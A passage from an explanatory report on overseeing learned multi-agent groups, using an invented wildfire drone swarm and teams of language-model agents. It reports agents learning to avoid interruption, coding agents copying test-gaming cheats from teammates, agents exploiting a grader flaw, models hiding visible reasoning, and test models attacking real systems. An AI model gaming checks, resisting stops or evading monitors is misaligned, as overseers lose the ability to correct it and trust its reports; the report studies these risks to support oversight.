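Suppose the invented group normally spreads out as it climbs, with a correlation of 0.8 between height and spread. If it is 1.5 standard deviations higher than usual and 1.5 more spread out, the score is 2.5, which is ordinary. The score rises to 22.5 if the group is at the same height but 1.5 standard deviations less spread out than usual. Neither measure would attract attention alone, but this group does not normally bunch together as it climbs. The calculation takes a few hundred multiplications even with 20 measures, so it can run at every step. Engineers have to test the method by putting known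 faults into simulated flights and counting how many it detects. Like any other monitor, it raises false alarms.

The score can't misrepresent the policy's reasons because it doesn't describe them. But it detects unusual behavior, which isn't the same as harmful behavior. The hypothetical drones learned in the simulator to rise in rows, so the detector would raise no alarm when they did this and closed the corridor. It might raise one when the group handled a new kind of smoke well. The detector can supplement a direct measure of the corridor but can't replace one.

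### Reading what language-model agents write

The supervisor of a team of language-model agents can read the agents' messages and, with many models, the reasoning they write before they act. The messages are better evidence of coordination because other agents act on them. If one agent wrongly writes that the tests have passed and a second then releases the software, the supervisor can see how the error spread. Unlike a display of drone positions, written reasoning can reveal an intention before the agent acts on it.

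This source of insight is getting weaker. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. It adds that other methods can't yet fully replace monitoring visible reasoning. An OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that the ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Supervisors should therefore expect to see less of the reasoning in later models, even if nobody intends to hide it.

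Alarming text in an agent's reasoning is still worth acting on, but the absence of such text is poor evidence that nothing is wrong. The supervisor's display should put each agent's account next to what the agent did, such as the files it changed and the commands it ran, and highlight any mismatch. The record of actions should come from the computer on which the agents work, because an agent's own report could contain the same error as its reasoning.

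### One screen for the wildfire group

A map of the fire fills the left half of the supervisor's screen, with each area coloured by the age of its latest picture. Outlines mark the subgroups, each with a number and an arrow. Individual drones appear only if their readings differ from their neighbours' or they are in restricted airspace.

The right half shows the helicopter corridor as the pilot would see it on approach, with each nearby drone as a dot at its true height. A bar underneath shows the widest gap, with a mark at the 100 metres the pilot needs. Next to the bar is the number of forecasts in which the corridor closes. The helicopter's position comes from its own transponder rather than the drones' network, so that one fault can't corrupt both its position and theirs.

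Most of the time this panel is empty and the bar reads 300 metres. The permit system should keep the reading from falling below 100, so the panel matters most when that system has failed. When the fire flares, five dots rise into the corridor in a row and the bar drops to 50 metres. A line of text appears: "Corridor blocked. Five drones climbing. Heat rising below. Helicopter due in 90 seconds." The text does not present the heat as the cause of the climb, because the software has measured both but the policy outputs no reason. The supervisor can open the heat image from the middle drone to check.

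The panel must also show what is unknown. When a drone stops transmitting, leaving its dot at the last reported position would be misleading, because at 12 metres a second the drone could be 60 metres away after five seconds. The software therefore replaces the dot with a grey patch whose edge spreads at that speed, and treats the patch as blocked. If the drone was in the middle of the corridor, after five seconds only 90 metres on either side of the patch are certainly clear, and the bar turns red.

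To notice effects that nobody listed before the flight, the supervisor needs a button that restores the display of all 60 drones as dots in three dimensions, and enough quiet minutes in her shift to look at it.

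## Stopping, redirecting or correcting a learned group

Once her screen shows a blocked corridor, the supervisor has to send the group a command. In the invented wildfire case she has six, listed here from mildest to strongest:

| Command | How it reaches the drones | If a drone misses it | What training may have lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a goal | Planning software sends new areas to map | It keeps mapping the old area | A new goal in mid-manoeuvre |
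| Tighten a limit | Each drone's shield loads a new number | It keeps the old limit | Shields overriding many drones at once |
| Remove a drone | A message to that drone and a notice to the others | It flies on while the others treat it as gone | A smaller group |
| Take over a drone | A stream of commands from the supervisor | It hovers, or returns to its policy | A neighbour that doesn't follow the policy |
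| Pause all | A broadcast | It flies on among hovering drones | Dozens of motionless neighbours |
| End the mission | A broadcast, then a landing time for each drone | It maps until its battery runs low | A crowd around the landing site |

The order reflects how much of the group's own behaviour each command replaces, not how risky the command is. Ending the mission sends 60 drones towards one landing site, which may be more dangerous than another minute of mapping.

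Giving the group a new goal is a mild intervention because the policy stays in control and has pursued many goals in training, although the timing matters in a swarm with neglect benevolence. Tightening a limit can be more disruptive than it seems. If the supervisor lowers the ceiling from 100 metres to 60 while most drones are at 90, dozens of shields override the policy at once, and the drones descend together in a way that the simulator may never have produced. Lowering the ceiling ten metres at a time would be less disruptive. If the supervisor takes over a drone, she has to pilot it and has less attention for the other 59.

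### Commands that arrive late or not at all

The more drones a command addresses, the likelier it is to miss one. Suppose that each drone in the invented group has a 98% chance of receiving a single transmission. The chance that all ten drones in a subgroup receive it is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. For all 60 it is

0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30.

A "pause all" command sent once would therefore usually fail to reach at least one drone. Sending it three times raises the chance that every drone receives it to above 99.9% if the losses are independent, but a drone behind a ridge will probably miss all three.

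Reversing the default is safer. With the expiring corridor permits, for example, a drone enters its fallback state when it stops receiving permission to continue. But one broken radio mast can then stop all 60 drones wherever they are.

A learned group also needs a rule for messages that arrive late. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a fleet of up to 96 two-armed robots that run the same learned policy but work separately. When a robot's control program crashes and restarts, an action computed for the robot's old position can still arrive and move it wrongly. The system therefore labels each action with the program that requested it, and the new program discards any action requested by the old one. A drone that resumes after a pause should likewise discard commands from before the pause.

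Drones also lose messages from one another. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports tests in which four learned, communicating agents received no messages for part of each run, although they had not been trained with such gaps. Performance declined gradually under moderate losses and clearly suffered when messages were missing 95% of the time. The result is encouraging for brief interruptions, but it concerns messages between agents, not a stop command from a person.

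### Why a stopped group may not be safe

Pausing the group just after five drones have closed the helicopter corridor would keep the corridor closed. Ordering the drones home could be worse. Many drones climb to a preset height before flying back, to clear trees and masts. If that height lies inside the corridor, the order could put dozens of drones in the helicopter's way.

What counts as a fallback state depends on the machine:

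| | Drones | Cars | Software agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual fallback | Hover, fly home or land | Pull over, or stop in the lane | Take no further steps |
| How long it can last | Minutes, until the battery runs low | Hours, if the place is safe | Often indefinitely |
| Main danger | Falling, or landing in the fire | Blocking traffic and emergency crews | Leaving a job half done |
| Added danger in a group | Crowded air and landing sites | Cars trapping one another | Agents waiting for work that never comes |

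A hovering drone uses up the energy it needs to get home. If it has nine minutes of battery left and base is four minutes away, it can pause for at most five minutes, less whatever reserve the fire service requires. A car can wait much longer, but it may block the road, as robotaxis did in the San Francisco blackout.

Stopping a software agent partway through a job can leave the work in an inconsistent state. An agent that halts while moving customer records may leave some in the old database and some in the new one, and a command it has already started may keep running. Designers can reduce this risk by letting an agent stop only between steps that leave the work consistent, with an immediate stop for emergencies. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that people can often restore a digital system from a saved copy, but that restoring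 a robot's software does not repair an object it has damaged. Some software actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone either.

Stopping everyone whenever one member fails also gets expensive as a group grows. In the run with 96 robots, a fault occurred about every 22 minutes. Only the affected robots restarted, and the fleet lost 1.3% of its working time. *Learning from Fleet Experience* estimates the alternative with a simple formula. With N robots, λ faults per robot per hour and a restart of the whole fleet that takes t hours, the share of time left for work is

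1 / (1 + N × λ × t).

If restarting the whole fleet took five minutes, the fleet would have lost about 19% of its time, and a fleet of 1,024 robots would lose 71%. Nobody measured a whole-fleet restart, and these robots don't rely on one another as members of a coordinated group do. Still, pausing all 60 drones whenever a motor overheats would leave a fire service little time for mapping.

The wildfire drones therefore need several fallback states and a fixed rule for choosing between them. A drone in the corridor might descend out of it, then hover if it has battery to spare, and otherwise fly home by a low route. It should land where it is only if the ground below isn't burning. This routine should be scripted and work without a radio, since radio failure may be the reason a drone needs it.

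### Taking 10 drones out of 60

Suppose the fire's edge is 12 kilometres long and the 60 drones are spaced 200 metres apart along it. Ten have overheating motors and must return to base. The other 50 can cover the edge at 240 metres apart, but how long they take to rearrange depends on which ten leave.

If every sixth drone leaves, no remaining drone has to move more than 180 metres, which takes 15 seconds at 12 metres a second. If the ten departing drones are all at one end of the row, the nearest remaining drone has to fly 1,980 metres, and the rearrangement takes 165 seconds. When it begins, two kilometres of the fire's edge have no drone above them. If the motors can last three more minutes, the supervisor should spread out the other 50 drones before withdrawing the ten.

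These times assume that planning software gives every drone its new place. Without it, each drone reacts only to its neighbours. If drones choose an action five times a second, the reaction to the gap takes about ten seconds to pass along a row of 50, even if each drone reacts at its next choice. A learned policy may also never restore equal spacing.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, De Souza Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026) studied losses of this kind in a simulated team of drones trained to coordinate as they collect data from ground sensors. Each drone observes its nearest teammates' positions and a marker showing which entries are real and which are empty. After training with many team sizes, the team stayed effective when it permanently lost members during a mission. Adding sudden losses to the training brought no consistent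 benefit.

In the researchers' earlier work, policies trained at one team size were effective in teams of that size or larger. Removing drones makes the team smaller, so engineers who trained the wildfire policy only with groups of 60 have little reason to trust it with 50 until they have tested it.

Removal is also simpler in the simulation than it would be over a fire. A lost drone in the simulation disappears from its teammates' observations at once, whereas the ten with overheating motors will stay in the air for several more minutes. The other 50 must stop treating them as teammates but keep avoiding them as obstacles, and a policy with only one category for "nearby drone" can't do both.

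Other researchers did find that practising faults helped. In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) added a program to training that chooses which agent malfunctions and when, concentrating on the moments that matter most to the team's performance. This consistently made learned teams more robust in several simulated tasks. The results don't necessarily conflict, because an agent that misbehaves at a critical moment is a harder problem than one that vanishes at random. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers tested a team trained to be robust in a simulated combat game by disabling the unit that healed the others. The weakest units fell back while healthier ones held the front, and the team still won. This is a single selected example,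 so it doesn't show how often such a team would fail.

### Agents that learn to avoid interruption

The drones discussed so far had finished learning, but an agent that keeps learning can also learn from being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, imagine a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although the person only wanted to keep it dry.

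Their remedy starts by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings. The chance that the agent takes action a becomes

θ × I × π_INT(a) + (1 − θ × I) × π(a).

Here π is the agent's ordinary policy and π_INT is the interruption policy, such as stepping back from a cliff. I is 1 when a stop signal applies and 0 otherwise, and θ is the probability that the agent obeys the signal. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite any interruptions, it tends towards the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

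Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Two standard methods both estimate how much future reward an action will bring, and differ in one term of the target towards which they adjust the estimate:

Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

If a person forces a poor next action, Sarsa lowers its estimate of the step that led there, while Q-learning ignores the forced choice. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa becomes so with a simple change. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that policy-gradient methods, which are common in multi-agent training, like unmodified Sarsa, are not safely interruptible, though a modification can sometimes fix them. It adds that an agent may also learn to seek interruption, which is no better than learning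 to avoid it.

The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, which it can't do if a person always stops it in the same place. So θ starts below 1 and rises towards it, and in the meantime the agent sometimes ignores the stop button. On one of the proposed schedules, with its constant at the highest allowed value, the agent would still ignore about 7% of stop signals after a million steps. A smaller constant reduces that but slows the learning. Ignored stop signals are tolerable in a simulator, but a fire service shouldn't accept them from aircraft in flight.

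### When several agents learn at once

Giving each agent a safely interruptible method doesn't make a group safely interruptible. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) explains why with an example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Both earn reward for arriving quickly and lose some for driving too close to the car in front. Adam, in the first car, often brakes by hand, but not when the second car is right behind him, because he fears a collision. The second car can therefore learn to follow closely, accepting a small penalty to avoid being slowed down. Adam then no longer dares to brake, even when there is snow on the road.

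The single-agent definition refers to the best policy, but in a group the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, and learning may never settle. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead define dynamic safe interruptibility by two conditions on the learning itself. First, interruptions must not prevent the agents from trying every combination of actions in every state indefinitely, even as θ rises to 1. Second, the way an agent updates its estimates must not depend on how likely interruptions are:

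Pr(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, s, a, θ) = Pr(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, s, a).

Qₜ stands for the agents' current estimates of future reward, s for the state, and a for the action whose value the agent is learning.

Joint action learners, which observe what every agent did and learn the value of each combination of actions, can meet both conditions if they explore enough and use a "neutral" learning rule, meaning that neither the update nor the recorded experience depends on θ once the state, the joint action and the current estimates are known. Q-learning is neutral in this sense, but ordinary Sarsa is not. This works because the outcome depends on the combination of actions, so an agent that knows the whole combination learns the same thing from it whether or not a person forced part of it.

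The same conditions are not enough for independent learners, which observe only their own actions. The proof uses a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward if they match. Suppose the second agent currently prefers 1 but chooses at random one time in five. When the first agent plays 0, it gets a match 10% of the time. If a person interrupts the second agent in 90% of steps and forces it to play 1, the first agent gets a match only 1% of the time when it plays 0. It can't see the interruptions, so it learns to rate 0 lower than it would without them.

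As a remedy, every agent receives a signal after any step in which someone interrupted one of them, and all the agents leave that step out of their learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this pruning makes independent learners dynamically safely interruptible if they use a neutral learning rule and explore enough.

Pruning discards a lot of data in a large group. If each of 60 learning drones were interrupted in 1% of steps, independently of the others, only about 55% of the steps (0.99⁶⁰) would remain. Pruning can also mislead the agents. If people interrupted only when an action was about to lead to one particular state, deleting those steps would teach the agents that this state can't be reached. The proof rules out such cases by assuming that an interruption doesn't depend on the outcome once the state and the joint action are known, and that the agents can observe the whole state.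 The second assumption fails if a supervisor stops the drones because she heard over the radio about a helicopter that they can't observe.

The proofs are also limited to agents that store their estimates in a table rather than a neural network. Centralized training resembles joint action learning because the critic receives every agent's action, but the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to it.

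### When the policy no longer learns

Freezing the policy before deployment avoids most of this. The wildfire drones can't learn to avoid stops, even after twenty in one afternoon, because their network doesn't change during flight.

The problem returns if engineers use that afternoon's flights to retrain the policy. Suppose most of the stops happened over one ridge where helicopters pass, and each stop reduced the team's mapping reward. The retrained policy might keep the drones away from the ridge, as the warehouse robot stayed indoors, and leave it unmapped. Stop commands practised in the simulator can have the same effect if the lost reward is attributed to whatever the drones were doing when they were stopped. Engineers should still practise them, but they need to mark each interruption and check whether the new policy avoids places where interruptions were common.

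### People correcting a learned team

Sometimes people want a learned group to learn from an intervention. *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated airport that five learned drones defend against one intruder. The drones share a reward but can't directly observe one another, so they coordinate only loosely. A person can take over a drone by selecting it and clicking a point on the map. The person's command overrides the policy's until the drone reaches the point or the person deletes it.

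Eleven volunteers first controlled all five drones themselves and later corrected drones that had already learned the task. In the harder of two scenarios, volunteers in full control won 64% of the time, compared with about 80% for drones trained without help. Drones trained with 500 corrected episodes passed 80% success within 1,000 training episodes. Drones trained without help needed several thousand and ended up about 10% less successful.

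Participants also reported less mental effort, time pressure and frustration when they corrected drones than when they controlled all of them. Everyone did the correcting second, so practice may explain part of the difference. Participants could pause the simulation, and its messages were perfect and instantaneous. The results show that people can usefully correct five drones under those conditions, but they don't show that one person could correct 60 drones over a fire.

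In the fleet study, correcting one robot also affected the others. During the first stage of training, operators watched robots fold clothes, pack phones and do three other tasks, and took over when a robot made a mistake. The system pooled the takeovers from many robots, used them to update the shared policy, and sent the new version back to the fleet. Average success over the five tasks rose from 36.3% to 81.0%.

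In the same way, a wrong correction on one robot can change the behaviour of all of them. Nobody tested this directly, but the study provides slight indirect evidence. On three harder tasks, training on takeovers from a single robot could leave the policy worse than before, possibly because it had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

The researchers used only takeovers from successful attempts, and dropped the first moments of each one, when operators tend to hesitate or move abruptly. They also ignored the samples in each batch that differed most from what the policy would have done, though they noted that a large difference doesn't prove the person wrong. This last filter could be harmful for safety corrections, because a rare but correct emergency manoeuvre may differ from the policy as much as a slip of the hand does. It would also let through mild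 mistakes that many operators share.

Islam and colleagues likewise kept only episodes that ended in a win. Such a filter depends on someone judging the outcome correctly. Luo and colleagues warn that training can reinforce a mistaken judgement, which robots can then act on. For example, a flight that produced a good map while blocking the helicopter might be counted as a success. A fire service should therefore test a corrected policy in simulation and on a few drones before installing it on all 60, and keep the previous version ready to restore.

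### How cheating spreads among language-model agents

Agents can also change one another's behaviour without retraining. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on language-model agents that wrote code and could read their teammates' submissions in a shared record. Each programming problem came with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agents had instructions not to write code aimed at the tests, and to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

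When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The models' weights never changed, so freezing a model before deployment does not protect against this.

Rejecting the cheat gave little protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it. In another, a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Even after a rejection, the next agent could still see working code that passed the test. Vaid did not test whether deleting the cheat from the record would stop the spread.

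To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of that gap may come from differences between the problems, but the experiments that varied only what an agent saw in the record also suggest that seeing others cheat makes agents more likely to cheat.

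Warnings worked better than rejection if they came early. With one cheater and no label on its code, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning from an honest agent in the team chat, 12 did, and after two warnings, two did. Once the cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% still cheated after a warning. Replacing the agent also helped. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% for agents with no such history.

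Most of the experiments used a single model, and all of them used programming problems with a faulty test. Results also differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

A less controlled case shows how fast this can happen. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's account of 100 agents working on 71 open mathematical problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

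### Whether acting on one agent is enough

Shutting down the agent that found the flaw would have left the trick in the library. A supervisor would also have had to close the library, suspend the grader, and probably restart any agents that had already read the entry. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson concludes from three other cases that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups. A repair that works on one agent may likewise fail to work on the group.

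Acting on one agent can be enough when the fault is in that agent alone, the others haven't copied the fault, and they can manage without the agent. This could be the case for a drone with a failing motor, if the group can close the gap it leaves. But if a drone misreads smoke because of its learned policy, acting on that drone isn't enough, since the other 59 carry the same policy.

In the helicopter corridor, removing any one of the five hypothetical drones opens a gap of exactly 100 metres, just enough for the pilot. But the other four respond to their neighbours, and if they spread out evenly, the widest gap shrinks to 60 metres, which is too narrow. The supervisor therefore has to order the whole row down. The supervisor also has to bar the rest of the group from the corridor, because the fire below is still hot enough to send other drones up.

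## Keeping records from which joint behaviour can be reconstructed

Ordering the row of drones out of the helicopter corridor solves the problem for that afternoon. To prevent a repeat, the fire service has to find out why five drones rose together. No drone or person saw the whole event, so the service has to reconstruct it from what the drones and the supervisor's console recorded.

Records serve three tasks, each with its own deadline. The first is to detect a problem while it can still be stopped by someone, who may have only seconds to prevent the harm in the hypothetical wildfire case. The second is to find a problem soon afterwards among hours of ordinary flight, ideally before the group flies again with the same fault. The third is to establish the cause, which can take weeks and requires records detailed enough to rerun the event.

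Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the separate tools the company uses for the first two tasks when it tests its language models. If a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, a live classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Other monitors search stored transcripts after the tests, but neither tool establishes a cause.

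### What to log

At five choices a second, the 60 drones produce 60 × 5 × 3,600 = 1,080,000 action records an hour. At 100 bytes each, that is 108 megabytes. If every drone also kept a 100-kilobyte camera image for each choice, the images would add 108 gigabytes an hour, too much for most field radios to send. The drones could send the action records to base as they fly and keep the images on board. If a drone burned, engineers would still know how it had moved but not what its camera had shown.

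Each task needs different details:

| Record | To notice a problem live | To find it soon afterwards | To establish the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Latest positions | Positions once a second | Everything each policy received, at every choice |
| Actions | Shield overrides | Shield overrides, with times | Every choice, before and after the shield |
| Messages between drones | Share lost | Gaps and bursts | Content, with times sent and received |
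| Policy version | Any drone that differs | Version on each flight | The exact network |
| Limits in force | Current limits | Every change | Limits loaded on each drone at each moment |
| Alarms | Active alarms | All alarms, including dismissed ones | The readings behind each alarm |
| Supervisor's screen | Not needed | Which views she opened | What was visible at each moment |
| Commands | Drones that haven't confirmed | Time from alarm to command | When each drone received and applied it |
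| Clocks | Age of each reading | One common time | Error of each drone's clock |

Differences between the drones' clocks can obscure which drone reacted to which. Suppose engineers want to know whether the second drone in the row climbed because of the heat or because the first drone had climbed. A drone can react to its neighbour within a fifth of a second, so if the two clocks differ by half a second, the log may put the reaction before the action that prompted it. Satellite navigation receivers keep time far more accurately than this, but a drone's clock may drift if it loses the signal in smoke or behind a ridge. Numbering every message helps because engineers can match each message's receipt to its sending, which must have come first.

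Investigators need the record of what the supervisor's screen showed to judge her fairly. Without it, they will know from the drones' logs that the corridor was closing, and may assume she could have known too.

Before anything goes wrong, engineers can check the log by feeding the recorded observations into the recorded version of the policy. If the resulting actions differ from the recorded ones by more than rounding error, the log is missing something that influenced the drones, such as the policy's memory of earlier readings or, if the policy chooses partly by chance, the random numbers it used.

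### Choosing which minutes to review

A person can review a flight by watching an animation of it instead of reading a million records an hour. Event triggers select the parts worth watching. In the invented case, software could save a one-minute clip whenever an alarm sounds, the supervisor sends a command, a drone enters a fallback state or the corridor's widest gap falls below 100 metres. With 12 such events an hour, a reviewer would watch 12 minutes of clips for each hour of flight.

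Triggers detect only the kinds of event that someone anticipated. If the engineers had never considered the corridor, five climbs within the 20-metre limit would not have set off a trigger. Anthropic faced a similar difficulty after some of its models attacked real systems during security tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A search for attempted escapes alone could have missed these attacks, because the models had not broken out of anything.

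Random sampling doesn't require anyone to predict which moments will matter, but it is poor at finding rare events. If a problem shows up in one minute out of 20, a reviewer who watches 59 randomly chosen minutes has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it shows up in one minute every ten hours, she has to watch about 1,800 minutes, or 30 hours, for the same chance. Sampling is therefore better for checking the triggers than for finding rare problems. A reviewer who keeps finding problems in minutes that set off no trigger knows that the list of triggers is too short.

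Logging software should sample moments and save every drone's record from each one. If it instead sampled 10% of each drone's records independently, the chance of saving all five drones' choices from any given instant would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The log would look like a fair sample of the flight but contain almost no record of what all five drones did at the same time.

The full action log is also worth keeping after the review, because when someone discovers a new kind of problem, engineers can write a trigger for it and run it over every earlier flight, as Anthropic did with its transcripts. The records take up only 108 megabytes an hour, so deleting them would save very little space.

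### Rerunning an event with one action changed

A log records the events that preceded a harm, but does not show which of them the harm depended on. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show how counting can mislead. In a collection of attacks on language-model agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived through responses from online services, but 84.6% of the tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way, so the first figure does not show that such responses are especially dangerous. Similarly, if most of the wildfire group's alarms came from one ridge, engineers would first have to check how much of the group's flying took place there.

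They argue that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should rerun the situation without it. For the drones, such a counterfactual test would have four steps:

1. Restore the situation a few seconds before the harm, including positions, the policy's memory, limits, messages in transit, wind and fire.
2. Run it forward unchanged and check that the corridor closes as it did in the real flight.
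3. Restore it again, change one drone's action, and let everything else continue under the same policy.
4. Repeat both runs with many different gusts and flare-ups, and compare how often the corridor closes.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 situations from a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each in five copies. A fixed script, not a language model, took the actions. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 situations when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved data omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined the failures. Once the researchers recorded it, every copy matched the original. The final result was the same in all 24 situations even before the fix, so comparing only outcomes would not have revealed the problem.

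Nobody can restore a real fire this way, so the engineers have to simulate one from the drones' heat readings. If the unchanged run leaves the corridor open, they can't draw conclusions from the changed one.

Language models create a different difficulty, because a model hosted by an outside company may give different answers to the same input. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, deals with this by rerunning one decision many times and measuring how the share of bad outcomes changes. Rerunning an early decision also reruns all the later ones, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which rerunning the decision still makes a detectable difference. The method found the right step in a small artificial example with a known cause. It doesn't cover tools with real effects, such as sending email.

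### When no single change prevents the harm

The corridor shows how much the result of a counterfactual test depends on its design. Suppose engineers rerun the invented event and keep one or more of the five drones from climbing. They could make the others repeat their recorded moves, or let them respond to the change. Suppose that drones which respond spread out evenly across the 300-metre corridor. The helicopter needs a gap of 100 metres:

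| Drones kept down | Widest gap if the others repeat their moves | Widest gap if the others spread out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 metres | 50 metres |
| Any one | 100 metres | 60 metres |
| Any two | At least 100 metres | 75 metres |
| Any three | At least 100 metres | 100 metres |

If the other drones repeat their moves, keeping any one drone down opens the corridor. Each drone then seems fully responsible, and the shares of blame add up to 500%. If the other drones respond, no single change or pair of changes opens the corridor, so a team that tested the drones one at a time would conclude that none had caused the blockage.

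Shah describes the same problem for two decisions that cause a failure only together. Each looks either fully responsible or irrelevant, depending on what happens to the other during the test. He proposes using the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a result among those who jointly produced it. The method adds participants one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each changes the outcome when it joins. In his artificial example, the two decisions received 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third received about zero. The total was 0.909, almost exactly the correct 0.91.

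In the version of the corridor where drones respond, the blockage occurs when the third drone joins. Each drone comes third in one-fifth of the possible orders, so each receives a one-fifth share. With all 60 drones, engineers would have more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) combinations to test, so they would have to estimate the shares from a random sample of orders.

Equal shares are correct but give no reason to repair one drone rather than another. The engineers should test what the five drones had in common. They could rerun the event with a limit of two drones in the corridor, or with a version of the policy that doesn't make the drones rise in rows. If either change keeps the corridor open, they have found something to fix, and the table of authority shows who approved the old limit. If several such changes work equally well, the event has no single cause, and an incident form with one box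 for "cause" will produce a misleading record.

### Tracing failures in teams of language-model agents

Researchers have measured how well failures can be traced in teams of language-model agents, whose logs are readable text. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard benchmark, "Who and When", which contains 184 failures from 127 systems. The task is to name the agent and the step responsible for each failure. The responsible step, called the decisive error, is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

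Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels, or nearly half an hour per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and sometimes disagreed before agreeing on an answer. Language models did much worse. A method that gave a model the whole log at once named the right agent 53.5% of the time, and one that went through the log step by step found the right step 14.2% of the time. On short logs, the whole-log method found the right step less often than random guessing would have. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell to almost zero for every method.

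Newer models do better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report these best results from several models released since:

| | Short logs (9 steps on average) | Long logs (29 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Right agent | 66.7% | 82.1% |
| Right step | 52.4% | 39.3% |

No single model achieved all four. The scores on long logs are consistent with a test set of only 28 logs, where one log changes the result by 3.6 percentage points. Even so, the best models missed the right step in about half of the short logs and three-fifths of the long ones.

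Part of the difficulty may be that a model's answers leave out information present in its internal activity. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small open model while it processed the logs. The classifier found the right step in 47.6% of short logs, compared with 14.3% for the best way of asking the model directly. The classifier needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model usually don't have.

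Other researchers give the model a better-organised log. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) work out which steps used information from which earlier ones, then trace the failure back. This helps separate the original error from later steps that merely passed it on. Their method raised the best published step accuracy by 3.45 percentage points on the benchmark's long logs and 4.40 on its short ones. *CoLFA* (2026) groups steps by how agents handed work to one another.

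A prediction within a few steps of the right one may be good enough if a person checks the result, but *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports that many predictions on long logs were more than 30 steps off. Totals across many failures are more reliable than individual verdicts. In the original study, all three methods correctly identified the agent that most often caused failures in one system, which is useful for deciding what to improve but not for explaining a particular accident.

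The labels are also open to question. The experts judged what would have happened after a correction, but nobody reran the systems to check, so a perfect score would mean perfect agreement with three people's judgement. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, its successor, Who&When Pro, avoids this problem by replaying a run up to a chosen step and inserting one error there. This makes its 12,326 labels more trustworthy, but the failures are artificial.

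For a drone group, the bigger problem is the benchmark's assumption that exactly one agent acts at each step. The wildfire drones all act at once, so the earliest faulty step may contain five faulty actions, or five actions that are faulty only in combination. *ASCon* (2026) comes closer to this by allowing several faulty agents, each with its own list of steps.

### Recording what each claim is based on

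A complete transcript can still lack information an investigator needs. If one language-model agent releases software because another wrote that the tests had passed, the transcript shows who wrote what, but it may not show whether anyone ran the tests or whether the code changed afterwards.

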